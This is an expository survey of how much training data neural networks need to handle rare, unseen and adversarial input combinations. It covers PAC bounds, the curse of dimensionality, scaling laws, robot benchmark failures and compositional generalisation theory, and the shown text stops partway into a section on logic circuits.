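# How much training data neural networks need to handle rare and adversarial combinations of inputs

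## What is being counted: examples, combinations and kinds of failure

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. The number of examples needed depends heavily on what counts as success. A network that labels 99 percent of ordinary photographs correctly may still fail when familiar things appear in unfamiliar combinations, or when somebody alters a photograph to fool it. Mathematicians, experimenters and engineers of self-driving cars have tried to work out how much data would prevent such failures. Forecasters have used some of their answers to estimate how much data AI systems need to reach a given level of ability.

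### Training data and sample complexity

The training set consists of the examples a network learns from. Theorists treat each example as a random draw from a training distribution, which gives every possible input a probability. The test error is the share of fresh examples, usually drawn from the same distribution, that the network gets wrong.

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to bring its error below a stated level with a stated probability. In the notation of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), ε is the error the user will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk that the training set turns out uninformative and the learner misses the target, so the confidence is 1 − δ. Neither ε nor δ can be zero, because a random sample may happen to repeat a single example many times, and even a good sample leaves out some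 fine detail of the distribution. Leslie Valiant introduced this framework in 1984. It is now called "probably approximately correct" learning, in which "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

In the simplest result, a learner chooses from a finite list of H candidate rules, one of which is right. If it picks any rule that fits all its training examples, ln(H/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep its error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the examples. With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 1 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, the learner needs about 1,700 examples. Doubling the list adds only about 70 more, while halving ε doubles the number needed. A neural network can represent an enormous number of rules, and without further assumptions about the task, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

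### Three demands on a network

Researchers describe an input by its factors, features that can take several values, such as the colour of an object, the weather in a street scene or the verb of a command. A combination assigns one value to every factor. A rare combination has very low probability under the training distribution, whether or not it occurs in the training set. An unseen combination is absent from the training set, although each of its values occurs there.

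Sample complexity normally means the number of examples needed to reach low average error, which is a weak requirement. If a combination appears once in a million draws, a network can get it wrong every time and lose only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy.

Requiring correct answers on rare and unseen combinations is stricter, because each combination matters however seldom it occurs. One could try to meet this requirement by setting the average error ε below the combination's probability. In the formula above, lowering ε from 1 percent to one in a million multiplies the number of examples needed by 10,000. No ε is small enough if the training distribution never produces the combination.

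Adversarial inputs are chosen by somebody, within stated limits, to make the network fail. They are measured by robust error, the share of test inputs that some allowed change can make the network get wrong. A change counts however unlikely it would be in nature, because the attacker needs only one that works. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an early physical demonstration in which black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a road-sign classifier misread it as a sign of the attackers' choosing in 100 percent of laboratory images and 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving vehicle.

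### A robot that meets one demand and fails the others

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Many groups test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks like putting salad dressing in a basket, and the best models succeed more than 90 percent of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted almost imperceptibly. A high score therefore shows little beyond low average error on the training distribution.

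Zhou and colleagues then tested a model on a new combination of two familiar tasks. The model could pick up a bowl and place it on the stove, and it could turn on the stove. When told to do both in that order, it consistently failed, replaying fragments of movements from training.

Moving the objects hurt performance about as much. The success rates of two tested models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the target had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual place. The paper's headline figure, a collapse to 0.0 percent, applies only to the worst cases. π0.5, a larger network trained on more varied data, still succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects.

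A shifted object or a new camera angle is, strictly, a new value of one factor. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) distinguishes this case from unseen combinations of familiar values. The distinction matters for counting because a model needs data about each missing value but may handle missing combinations without more data. New values alone can greatly reduce performance. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an open model, OpenVLA-OFT, by changing one factor at a time. Its success rate fell from 97.1 percent to 92.4 with new background textures, to 59.7 with a new camera viewpoint and to 37.2 when the arm started in a different pose.

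They also tested changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two changes acted independently, each would cut success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present. For example, two changes that each cut success from 100 to 80 percent would together cut it to 64 percent. Measured success was consistently lower than independence predicts, so testing each factor alone would have overestimated how well the robot performs when several things change at once.

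In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed image patches that an attacker can place in the camera's view. The patches substantially raised the failure rate of leading models on the same LIBERO benchmark, and the attacker did not need to know the model's architecture. The group also proposed a defence that recovered much of the lost performance.

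More varied data helps with some kinds of change more than others. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 varied demonstrations, success under new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but under new starting poses it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. Newer systems are also uneven. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reached 88.1 percent success under sensor noise but lost 21.3 points when objects moved. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instruction cut π0.5's success rate on two-armed tasks by 63.6 percent relative to the original wording. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) typically reverted to the task it had trained on when instructed to do a different one. Most of these tests ran in simulation, on models tuned to a small set of tasks, so they show that a high average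 can hide such failures but not how common the failures are in robots with broader training.

### Counting combinations

Inputs with eight factors of ten values each have 10⁸ (100 million) possible combinations. Coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear in the training set. If all combinations were equally likely, a billion examples would give nearly 100 percent coverage, because each combination would appear ten times on average.

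This quickly stops working as factors are added. Twenty factors with ten values each allow 10²⁰ combinations, and a billion examples with no repeats would cover only one in a hundred billion of them. *Deep Nets* (2018), an essay on neural networks in computer vision, argues that real scenes, especially video of people interacting with the world, have the same problem, and that a dataset would have to be exponentially large to capture them.

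Unequal probabilities do as much harm, even with few factors. Suppose each factor independently has a 1 percent chance of taking its one unusual value, so the probabilities multiply. The last column of the table uses a rule derived below.

| Unusual values that must occur together | Probability | Expected number in 10⁹ examples | Draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
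| 1 | 10⁻² | 10 million | about 300 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | about 3 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | about 300 million |
| 6 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | about 3 trillion |

A billion examples would contain a particular set of three unusual values about a thousand times, but would almost certainly never contain a particular set of six. Unusual combinations are common as a group even when each one is nearly absent. Eight factors offer 56 ways to choose three, and about 54,000 of the billion examples would contain at least three unusual values.

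Independence is a strong assumption, and correlation can change the counts by orders of magnitude in either direction. Snow, a low sun and pedestrians in heavy coats tend to occur together. If snow appears in 1 percent of examples, a low sun in half of those, and pedestrians in heavy coats in half of what remains, all three appear together in 0.25 percent of examples. That is 2.5 million times in a billion examples, instead of the 1,000 expected under independence. Combinations of values that tend to exclude each other are far rarer than the product of their individual probabilities.

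When two factors always change together, a model cannot learn from the data which one determines the right answer, and adding more examples with the same correlation does not help. Fei and colleagues suspected a similar problem in LIBERO, where the scene often reveals the task. When they removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, success fell nearly to zero.

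One appearance in the training set also does not guarantee that a network learns from an example. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng consider the case where only a small share ρ of the training examples carries information about dangerous events. At each step, training averages over a batch of examples to decide how to adjust the parameters. Under their assumptions, the variance of that average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the informative examples contributed. For a share of one in a million, a value they use in the 2022 preprint, the variance is at least a million times as large. They describe this growth as exponential in rarity because they define rarity as the number of zeros in the probability. In terms of the probability itself, the growth is 1/ρ, in line with the table. They acknowledge that their assumptions fit best at the start of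 training.

Covering every pair of factor values takes far fewer examples than covering every full combination. Pairwise coverage is the share of possible pairs that occur together in the training set. Eight factors of ten values have only 2,800 such pairs, and every example contains 28 of them. If all values were equally likely, a thousand random examples would probably include every pair. Software testers have long relied on this approach. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that they build small sets of tests that include every interaction among a chosen number of factors, such as two or three, on the assumption that few failures need more factors than that to occur. Whether this assumption holds for neural networks is an empirical question.

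### How many draws it takes to see a rare event

If an event has probability p on each independent draw, the chance that N draws all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting the latter to 95 percent gives (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, or N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so N ≈ 3/p. A 99 percent chance takes about 4.6/p draws.

The same algebra gives an upper limit on the rate of a failure that nobody has observed. If a system failed more often than 3/N, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing N trials without a failure. N trials without a failure therefore support, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of at most about 3/N. Drug safety researchers call this the "rule of 3" and use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating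 safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. LIBERO's protocol runs each task 50 times, so a robot that succeeded every time might still have a failure rate of 6 percent. The same reasoning applied to crashes explains why proving a self-driving car safe takes so many miles on the road.

Both uses of the rule need independent trials from the distribution that the system will face in use. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that such a sample of images can be assembled for many domains, and they argue that a larger dataset does not solve the problem. They are right about size, because adding photographs from the wrong distribution only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. One partial remedy, from *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*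 (2022), is to split the test images by whether the training set covers their combinations of values and to report accuracy separately for each group. The rule gives no protection against an attacker, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random.

### Seeing a combination or working it out

These counts matter only when a network can't work out the answer from the parts of a combination and has to see the combination itself to handle it.

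Two extreme cases show how much the number of examples needed depends on the rule linking combinations to answers. In both, the 10⁸ combinations are equally likely and every answer is yes or no. If each combination's answer were set by an independent coin flip, the learner could only memorise, and would guess wrong half the time on combinations it had not seen. It would need about 390 million examples to bring its expected error down to 1 percent. If the answer instead depended on only one factor, and the learner were not told which, there would be at most 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 candidate rules. By the formula for finite lists, about 1,200 examples, or roughly one for every 83,000 combinations, would then be enough to reach the same error level with 95 percent confidence.

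Real tasks lie somewhere between a coin flip and a single factor, and it is hard to tell in advance where. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) reports one success and one failure. When the direction of a shadow was split into a horizontal and a vertical factor, a robot's network with training data for right-bottom and left-middle also handled right-middle and left-bottom. The network failed to transfer to unseen combinations when the two factors were the position and direction of the light source.

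## Worst-case theory: why the data needed can grow exponentially

Answers set by independent coin flips are a worst case, because the answer for one combination gives no information about the answer for any other. In most tasks, similar inputs have similar answers. Researchers in worst-case theory calculate how many examples a learner needs when it can rely only on this similarity. That number grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

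### Covering a cube with examples

Suppose an input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, making it a point in a d-dimensional cube with edges of length 1. A function f gives the correct answer, also a number, at each point. The learner knows only that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that if no coordinate changes by more than r, the answer changes by at most L × r. The learner must predict f to within ε everywhere in the cube, using examples that give its exact value at points the learner chooses.

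An example at a point x determines the answer to within ε at every point whose coordinates are all within ε/L of those of x. These points form a small cube with side 2ε/L. About L/(2ε) small cubes fit along each edge of the large cube, so about (L/(2ε))ᵈ fill it. If the learner has one example at the centre of each small cube and copies the answer of the nearest example, its error is never more than ε.

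No method can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer examples. The small cubes would then have too little total volume to fill the large one, so some point z would be more than ε/L away from every example. Suppose every example has the answer 0. One function that fits them increases at the maximum rate L with distance from the nearest example, so it exceeds ε at z. The negative of this function also fits the examples and is below −ε at z. Any prediction at z is therefore wrong by more than ε for at least one of the two functions.

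With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the count is 5ᵈ, which is 25 examples for d = 2, about 9.8 million for d = 10 and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for d = 100. A looser tolerance of ε = 0.25 lowers the base from 5 to 2, which reduces the count to 1,024 for d = 10 and about 10³⁰ for d = 100.

Random examples are less efficient than chosen ones because they land in some small cubes repeatedly before reaching others. It takes about 160 million random examples, on average, to put at least one in each of the 9.8 million cubes. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis, describes the same obstacle in terms of distance. The typical distance between nearest neighbours among P random points shrinks only as P^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many points.

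### Noise, smoothness and average error

Real labels are often noisy, and most users ask only for a low average error. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone worked out the minimax rate for these conditions, which is the best error that any learner can guarantee on the hardest function in a class. With n examples, the guaranteed average squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Here s measures smoothness and is roughly the number of derivatives that stay within fixed limits. When s = 1, the function can change only at a limited rate, as above, and when s = 2, the same limit also applies to its slope.

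The formula comes from balancing two errors. For s = 1, suppose the learner cuts the input space into cubes of side h and predicts the average of the noisy answers in each cube. The true function varies by an amount proportional to h within a cube, which contributes a squared error of about h². Each cube holds about n × hᵈ examples, and averaging their noisy answers leaves a squared error of about 1/(n × hᵈ). Smaller cubes reduce the first error and increase the second. The total is close to its minimum when the two are equal, which happens at h = n^(−1/(2+d)) and gives an error of n^(−2/(2+d)). For smoother functions, the learner can fit a polynomial in each cube. The first error then becomes h²ˢ, and balancing the two errors again gives Stone's general formula.

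With s = 1, halving the average squared error takes 64 times the data at d = 10 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the data at d = 100. Removing all label noise only halves these multiples, to 32 and about 10¹⁵, because the exponent becomes −2/d.

Enough smoothness would remove the problem. At d = 100 and s = 50, halving the error takes only four times the data. But the function would need fifty well-behaved derivatives, and Favero considers it implausible that smoothness grows with the dimension in practice.

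### Why an average guarantee does not cover rare inputs

Stone's rate and the covering bound both concern the worst function in the class, but Stone's rate averages the error over inputs, while the covering bound also takes the worst input. Rare combinations barely affect an average, so the covering bound is the relevant guarantee for them.

Stone also showed that the largest error anywhere in the cube shrinks almost as fast as the average error, slower only by a logarithmic factor. But this result doesn't cover rare combinations, because he assumed that the probability density of the inputs stays above some fixed positive level throughout the cube. Under that assumption, every region receives its share of examples.

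Suppose snow appears in one image in a million, and the way the right answer depends on ten other factors in snow is unrelated to the way it does in clear weather. By the earlier count, covering the snowy cases takes 9.8 million snowy images, which means collecting nearly 10 trillion images in all. Far fewer images may be enough if the answers in snow resemble those in clear weather, but a worst-case guarantee must also hold when they don't.

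### Tables without a pattern

Factors such as colour take discrete values, and there may be no meaningful distance between those values. In the worst case, f is then an arbitrary table. With k factors of v values each, the table has vᵏ entries, and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest.

If a training set lacks one combination, two tables can agree with every example and still differ on the missing entry, so any answer a learner gives there is wrong for at least one of them. More computation or a better network cannot resolve this without an example of that combination or a further assumption about the table. The covering argument in effect reduces the continuous problem to such a table. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, each input dimension acts like a factor with five values.

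When a task requires learning a table, error can fall steeply as data is added even if the total data needed grows exponentially. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random walks between linked nodes. The task is to predict the next node, which amounts to learning a table of probabilities. Counting how often each node follows each other node gives an excess error of about B/D after D steps of data. The exponent of D is 1 however many nodes there are, and the size of the table affects only the constant B. If the next node depended on the last k nodes instead of one, the table could need a row for every sequence of k nodes. B would then grow exponentially with k, and so would the data needed to reach a given error, even though the error would still fall as 1/D.

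### Real inputs occupy a small part of the space

These bounds assume that the function to be learned could be any in the class, and that inputs fill the whole space. The second assumption is false for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and choosing those numbers at random would nearly always produce an image that looks like static.

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of directions in which the data vary. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, gives the example of points along a line in three-dimensional space, which have an intrinsic dimension of one because a single number locates each point. If the data lie on a smooth surface (a manifold) inside the larger space, the training data need to cover only that surface, so its dimension replaces d in the exponent.

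Researchers estimate this dimension from distances between neighbouring data points. One common method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. On a two-dimensional surface, this ratio is greater than two for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions, it is greater than two for only about one point in a thousand. Researchers can therefore estimate d from the distribution of the ratios. Petrini warns that such methods assume a smooth surface of fixed dimension, which a finite set of points cannot confirm.

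Replacing 150,528 with the intrinsic dimension greatly reduces the amount of data needed, but the amount is still far too large. Petrini puts the size of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at about 10 million images and cites an estimate of about 50 for its intrinsic dimension. Splitting each of the 50 directions in two, the coarsest division possible, gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cells, which is about 100 million times the number of images. Networks still learn to classify ImageNet well, so they cannot be relying on training images that cover the surface.

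Favero has a second reason to doubt that low dimension is the whole explanation. Kernel methods, an older family of algorithms, predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They already benefit from smoothness and low intrinsic dimension, yet they often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks. Deep networks must be using some further regularity. So the first premise also fails, because the functions that occur in practice are not arbitrary members of the class.

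### From intrinsic dimension to scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average error to its size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. Many are power laws, in which the error falls in proportion to N^(−α) as one of these quantities, N, grows. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the intrinsic dimension of the data determines α.

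Sharma and Kaplan also use small cubes in their derivation, but they count parameters instead of examples. A network with N adjustable parameters can divide a d-dimensional surface into about N pieces, each with a side of about N^(−1/d). If the network predicts a constant on each piece, its error is proportional to the side, so its squared error is proportional to N^(−2/d). Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, can fit a sloping plane on each piece. For a smooth function, the error is then proportional to the square of the side, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). They therefore predicted that α would be about 4/d for a generic function, and larger for an unusually simple one.

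Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, give the matching argument for data. With D training points, the distance between neighbors shrinks as D^(−1/d). The squared error of a network that fits a plane around each point then falls as D^(−4/d), which is the noise-free rate for functions with smoothness s = 2.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea by training "student" networks to imitate a randomly generated "teacher" network that used between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured α from the students' errors and d from distances between the students' internal activations, and found that 4/α was close to d. The same was true of small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs.

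Another of their experiments shows that dimension alone can make a task look harder than it is. They added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six, with no inputs in common. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but α matched the value expected from the larger part alone, because a network can learn the parts separately.

For language, the formula fit poorly. Earlier work had found α ≈ 0.076 for language models, which gives 4/α ≈ 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The observed α is consistent with the bound because it is above 4/90, but the difference is large in practice. Halving the error takes about 9,000 times as many parameters at the observed exponent and about 6 million times as many at 4/90. The measured dimension is also uncertain, because their method is fairly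 accurate up to about 20 dimensions but usually gives underestimates beyond that. Within a single passage of text, it gave a dimension of only about 7, and they concluded that one number may not describe language data well.

The best recent test comes from particle physics, where the laws of motion fix the dimension d, so nobody has to estimate it. A collision with n outgoing particles has 3n − 4 free variables. Bahl and colleagues trained networks to predict a quantity that determines how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. Across eleven types of collision, the exponents for dataset size were generally at or above the lower bound of 4/d, and they declined as particles were added. The exceptions were collisions with two outgoing particles, where error fell more slowly than the bound allows. The researchers tentatively attribute this to sharp peaks in the function, which break the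 smoothness assumption.

Even with the dimension known exactly, the bound was a poor estimate of the data needed. For one type of collision with d = 8, the bound on the exponent is 0.5, but the measured exponent was 0.94. Starting from the same small training run, Bahl and colleagues used each exponent to predict how many examples would bring the error down to 0.001. Using the bound, they predicted 560,000 examples, while the measured exponent gave 17,000, which is where the error reached the target.

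For language, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how error falls with more training data from two measurable properties of text, without using dimension. The uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word), given the n previous tokens, falls towards a floor as n^(−γ). The correlation between two tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β). With P tokens of training data, sampling noise hides any correlation weaker than about P^(−1/2), so a model can use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Substituting this distance for n in the first formula gives an error that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

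This predicts exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Language models the group trained from scratch improved at rates consistent with both predictions, without any parameter being fitted to the learning curves. The experiments were small, though, with a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, compared with 100,000 or more in leading models. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the context grows.

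Other results show that an exponent can suggest a dimension for data that have none. One of Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments used random walks on a random graph, whose nodes do not lie on a surface. Error still fell with the amount of data at an exponent of about 0.75, which would imply a surface of about five dimensions if read as 4/d. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) makes a similar point about modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Intrinsic dimension is undefined for that task, yet the standard estimators return a plausible number when the data are slightly perturbed.

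*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) infers dimensions from published scaling curves, using 2/α where Sharma and Kaplan use 4/α. The exponent of 0.076 then implies 26 dimensions instead of 53. The paper treats such values as order-of-magnitude estimates. They are not evidence for the link between dimension and exponent, because the paper assumes that link to calculate them. The link holds reasonably well as a bound for smooth functions of a few continuous variables, but nobody has shown that it explains the exponents of language models.

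### What a lower bound proves

A minimax lower bound means that every learner given too few examples will fail on some function in the class. That function may differ from one learner to another. No single function is hard for every learner, because a learner that started with that function as its guess would need no examples.

A limited rate of change alone cannot guarantee an accuracy of ε from fewer than (L/2ε)ᵈ examples. Such a guarantee requires a further assumption about the task. For any particular task that satisfies the rate limit, (L/2ε)ᵈ well-placed examples are always enough, and far fewer may be. Forecasts that use a worst-case bound to estimate what a real task needs therefore treat the maximum number of examples it could require as the minimum.

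How much less data a task needs than the worst case depends on its structure. The random hierarchy model is an artificial task in which small parts combine into larger ones over several levels. The number of examples a deep network needs to learn it grows only polynomially with the input dimension.

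## Theory with structure: when the parts are enough

Many tasks have structure beyond a limit on how quickly the answer changes with the input. If each part of an input affects the answer in the same way whatever the other parts are, a learner can learn the effect of each part separately and work out the answers for combinations it has never seen. Theorists have calculated how much less data a learner needs under several kinds of structure, and what the training data must contain for this to work.

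### Counting by the number of factors that interact

Six factors with ten values each have a million combinations. Under an additive rule, the answer for any combination equals the answer for a reference combination plus a fixed amount for each value that differs from the reference. Each factor has nine other values, so the rule has 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 free numbers. When answers are exact, a learner can find these numbers from 55 examples, consisting of the reference combination and the 54 combinations that differ from it in one factor. It can then calculate the remaining 999,945 answers.

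If pairs of factors interact, each pair of non-reference values needs its own correction. The six factors form 15 pairs with 9 × 9 = 81 corrections each, which adds 1,215 numbers and brings the total to 1,270. The same counting works for larger groups of factors.

| Most factors that interact at once | Free numbers in the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 55 |
| 2 | 1,270 |
| 3 | 15,850 |
| 4 | 114,265 |
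| 5 | 468,559 |
| 6 (arbitrary table) | 1,000,000 |

Noisy answers increase the amount of data needed, but it stays proportional to these numbers. Fitting p free numbers to n noisy examples by least squares leaves an average squared error of about p/n times the noise variance, so a pairwise rule needs about 23 times as much data as an additive one to reach the same error.

About 120 well-chosen examples can include every pair of values, but they are too few to determine 1,270 unknown numbers. Covering every pair therefore does not guarantee that a learner can handle unseen combinations, even when only pairs interact.

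A learner gets these savings only if it favours the simpler rule. A network that can represent any table can fit the 55 examples perfectly and still give any answer elsewhere. But a learner restricted to additive rules stays wrong wherever factors interact, however much data it receives.

### Which combinations the training data must include

Separate parts also reduce the exponent in the covering bound. For ten continuous inputs with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that bound was about 9.8 million examples. If the answer is the sum of one function of the first five inputs and another function of the last five, the learner can fix the last five while it covers the first five, and then do the reverse. This takes about 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 examples. The error still never exceeds 0.1, because the limit on the rate of change applies to the two functions combined.

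In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result that covers other ways of combining parts. Their running example is an image of two simple shapes, called sprites, one of which can hide part of the other. Five numbers describe each sprite: two for its position and one each for its shape, size and colour. The network receives all ten numbers and must draw the image.

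The theorem applies to a network that combines its parts in the same way as the process that generated the data. If such a network fits the training distribution perfectly, it also draws unseen combinations correctly under two main conditions. The first, compositional support, is that every setting of a sprite in the test images also occurs somewhere in the training distribution. The second, sufficient support, is that each setting occurs alongside enough different settings of the other sprite to reveal its whole contribution. For example, every pixel of a background sprite must be visible at least once.

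Wiedemer and colleagues trained two networks of similar size on 100,000 images in which one sprite varied freely while the other stayed in a fixed setting. They scored the networks with R², which is 1 for perfect images and 0 for a network that does no better than always drawing the average image. The network with a separate part for each sprite scored 0.951 over all combinations. The undivided network scored 0.948 on combinations like those in training but −0.500 over all combinations. It reached 0.931 when its training images came from the whole range of combinations, so it could represent the task but had learned the wrong rule from the narrower data.

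Dropping either condition caused failures even in the divided network. When the two sprites always had similar settings, part of the background sprite was always hidden, and the score over all combinations averaged 0.589, with large differences between runs. Allowing more variation around the same pattern raised the average score to 0.945. When the training images left out a range of positions for one sprite, the errors appeared in exactly that range.

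Additive rules can also fail when every value occurs but the combinations fall into separate groups. Suppose red and blue occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow occur only with triangles and stars. Adding 1 to the contributions of red and blue and subtracting 1 from those of squares and circles leaves every training answer unchanged, but it changes the prediction for a red triangle. More examples from the same two groups cannot show which prediction is right. Adding one red triangle to the training data would show this, and it would also determine the predictions for the other seven missing combinations. Connected support is the condition that rules out such separate groups.

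These conditions specify which combinations the data must include, but not how many examples a network needs. Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem requires a perfect fit on the training distribution and gives no error bound for an imperfect one. The conditions are also stricter than necessary in some cases. A version of the divided network that handled transparency scored 0.979 even though it violated the sufficient support condition.

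The theorem also assumes that the designer knows how the parts combine. Wiedemer and colleagues consider this approximately true for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language, where a network has to learn how the parts combine. A network can learn this in at least one simple case. The network in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) had a separate module for each of two inputs and was trained on functions that transform the sum of two one-variable functions. It gave correct answers outside the region of its training data. On a bell-shaped target, each module learned the right quadratic function, up to a constant offset and a change of scale. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) gives guarantees for sequences, including ones longer than any in training.

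### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which is inspired by the layered structure of language and images. Its inputs are strings of symbols, and the network must identify the class that generated each string.

To generate a string, the model starts from one of n_c classes and replaces it with one of m possible groups of s high-level features. It then replaces each feature with one of m possible groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels in total, producing a string of d = sᴸ symbols. The m groups that can replace a feature are synonyms, since swapping one for another never changes the class. The researchers draw the replacement rules at random once and keep them fixed for the whole task. No group can stand for two different features, so anyone who knows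 the rules can work back from a string to its class.

If s = 2, L = 3, m = n_c = 8 and each level has eight possible symbols, then a string has eight symbols, and generating it takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among eight alternatives. Each class therefore has 8⁷ strings, and the eight classes together have 8⁸, or about 16.8 million. In general, the number of strings is n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)), which grows exponentially with the length d.

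Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on strings of four symbols, varying the number of possible symbols. The amount of training data these networks needed grew in proportion to the total number of possible strings. The networks had to train on a substantial fraction of those strings just to reduce their error to 70 percent of the error from random guessing. If the same proportion holds for longer strings, the data needed grow exponentially with length.

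Deep networks needed only about n_c × mᴸ examples, or 8 × 8³ = 4,096 here. The researchers counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing, or 8.75 percent with eight classes. A network trained on about 4,096 strings can therefore correctly classify more than 91 percent of 16.8 million strings, nearly all of them new to it.

| Levels L | String length d | Possible strings | Examples for a deep network |
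|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 262,144 |

Each added level doubles the length of the string and squares the number of possible strings, but multiplies the data needed only by m. The number of examples needed therefore grows polynomially with the length d, here as d³. The task has neither of the helpful properties that worst-case theorists usually assume. The rule is not smooth, since changing a single symbol can change the class, and the inputs in this case fill the whole space of possible strings.

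Some pairs of symbols occur slightly more often in one class than in another, but within any class, synonymous pairs are equally common. A network that detects these frequencies can represent synonymous pairs by a single symbol, which halves the length of the string. Its next layers can do the same with the shortened string. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that exchanging synonyms stopped affecting the networks' inner layers at the same training set size at which the test error fell.

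The formula follows from comparing the differences in frequency with sampling noise. In the example above, each class has 8³ = 512 possible sequences of choices leading to a given position, where 64 different pairs can appear. Each pair therefore arises from 8 sequences on average, with random variation of about √8, or 35 percent. A training set of P examples contains about P/(8 × 64) examples with a given class and a given pair at that position. When P is 4,096, this is also 8, so the sampling noise is also about 35 percent. With fewer examples, noise hides the differences between pairs.

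Depth alone does not produce this reduction in training data. In the lazy regime, a network's parameters barely move from their random starting values, so its inner layers learn no new features. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks trained this way still needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the hierarchy of the task.

Hierarchy alone is not enough either. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules under which every group of symbols was equally common in every class, deep networks guessed almost at random even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible strings. The simplest case is parity, where the answer depends on whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Even knowing all but one of the bits gives no hint of the answer. A network can therefore fail to find a task's simple parts when none of them correlates with the label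 on its own.

### Counting the information in a logic circuit

Counting bits is one way to separate what the data contain from what a training method can extract. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) did this for random logic circuits that turn 32 input bits into 32 output bits. An arbitrary table with that many inputs and outputs takes about 137 billion bits to specify. Their circuits have five layers of 32 nodes, and each node either copies one bit from the layer below or applies a simple logical operation to two or three of them.

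Each node has 43,714 possible settings, or 15.4 bits, so the 160 nodes take 2,466 bits to specify. But many circuits compute the same function, because rearranging the nodes within a hidden layer doesn't change the output. Removing this duplication leaves about 1,868 bits.

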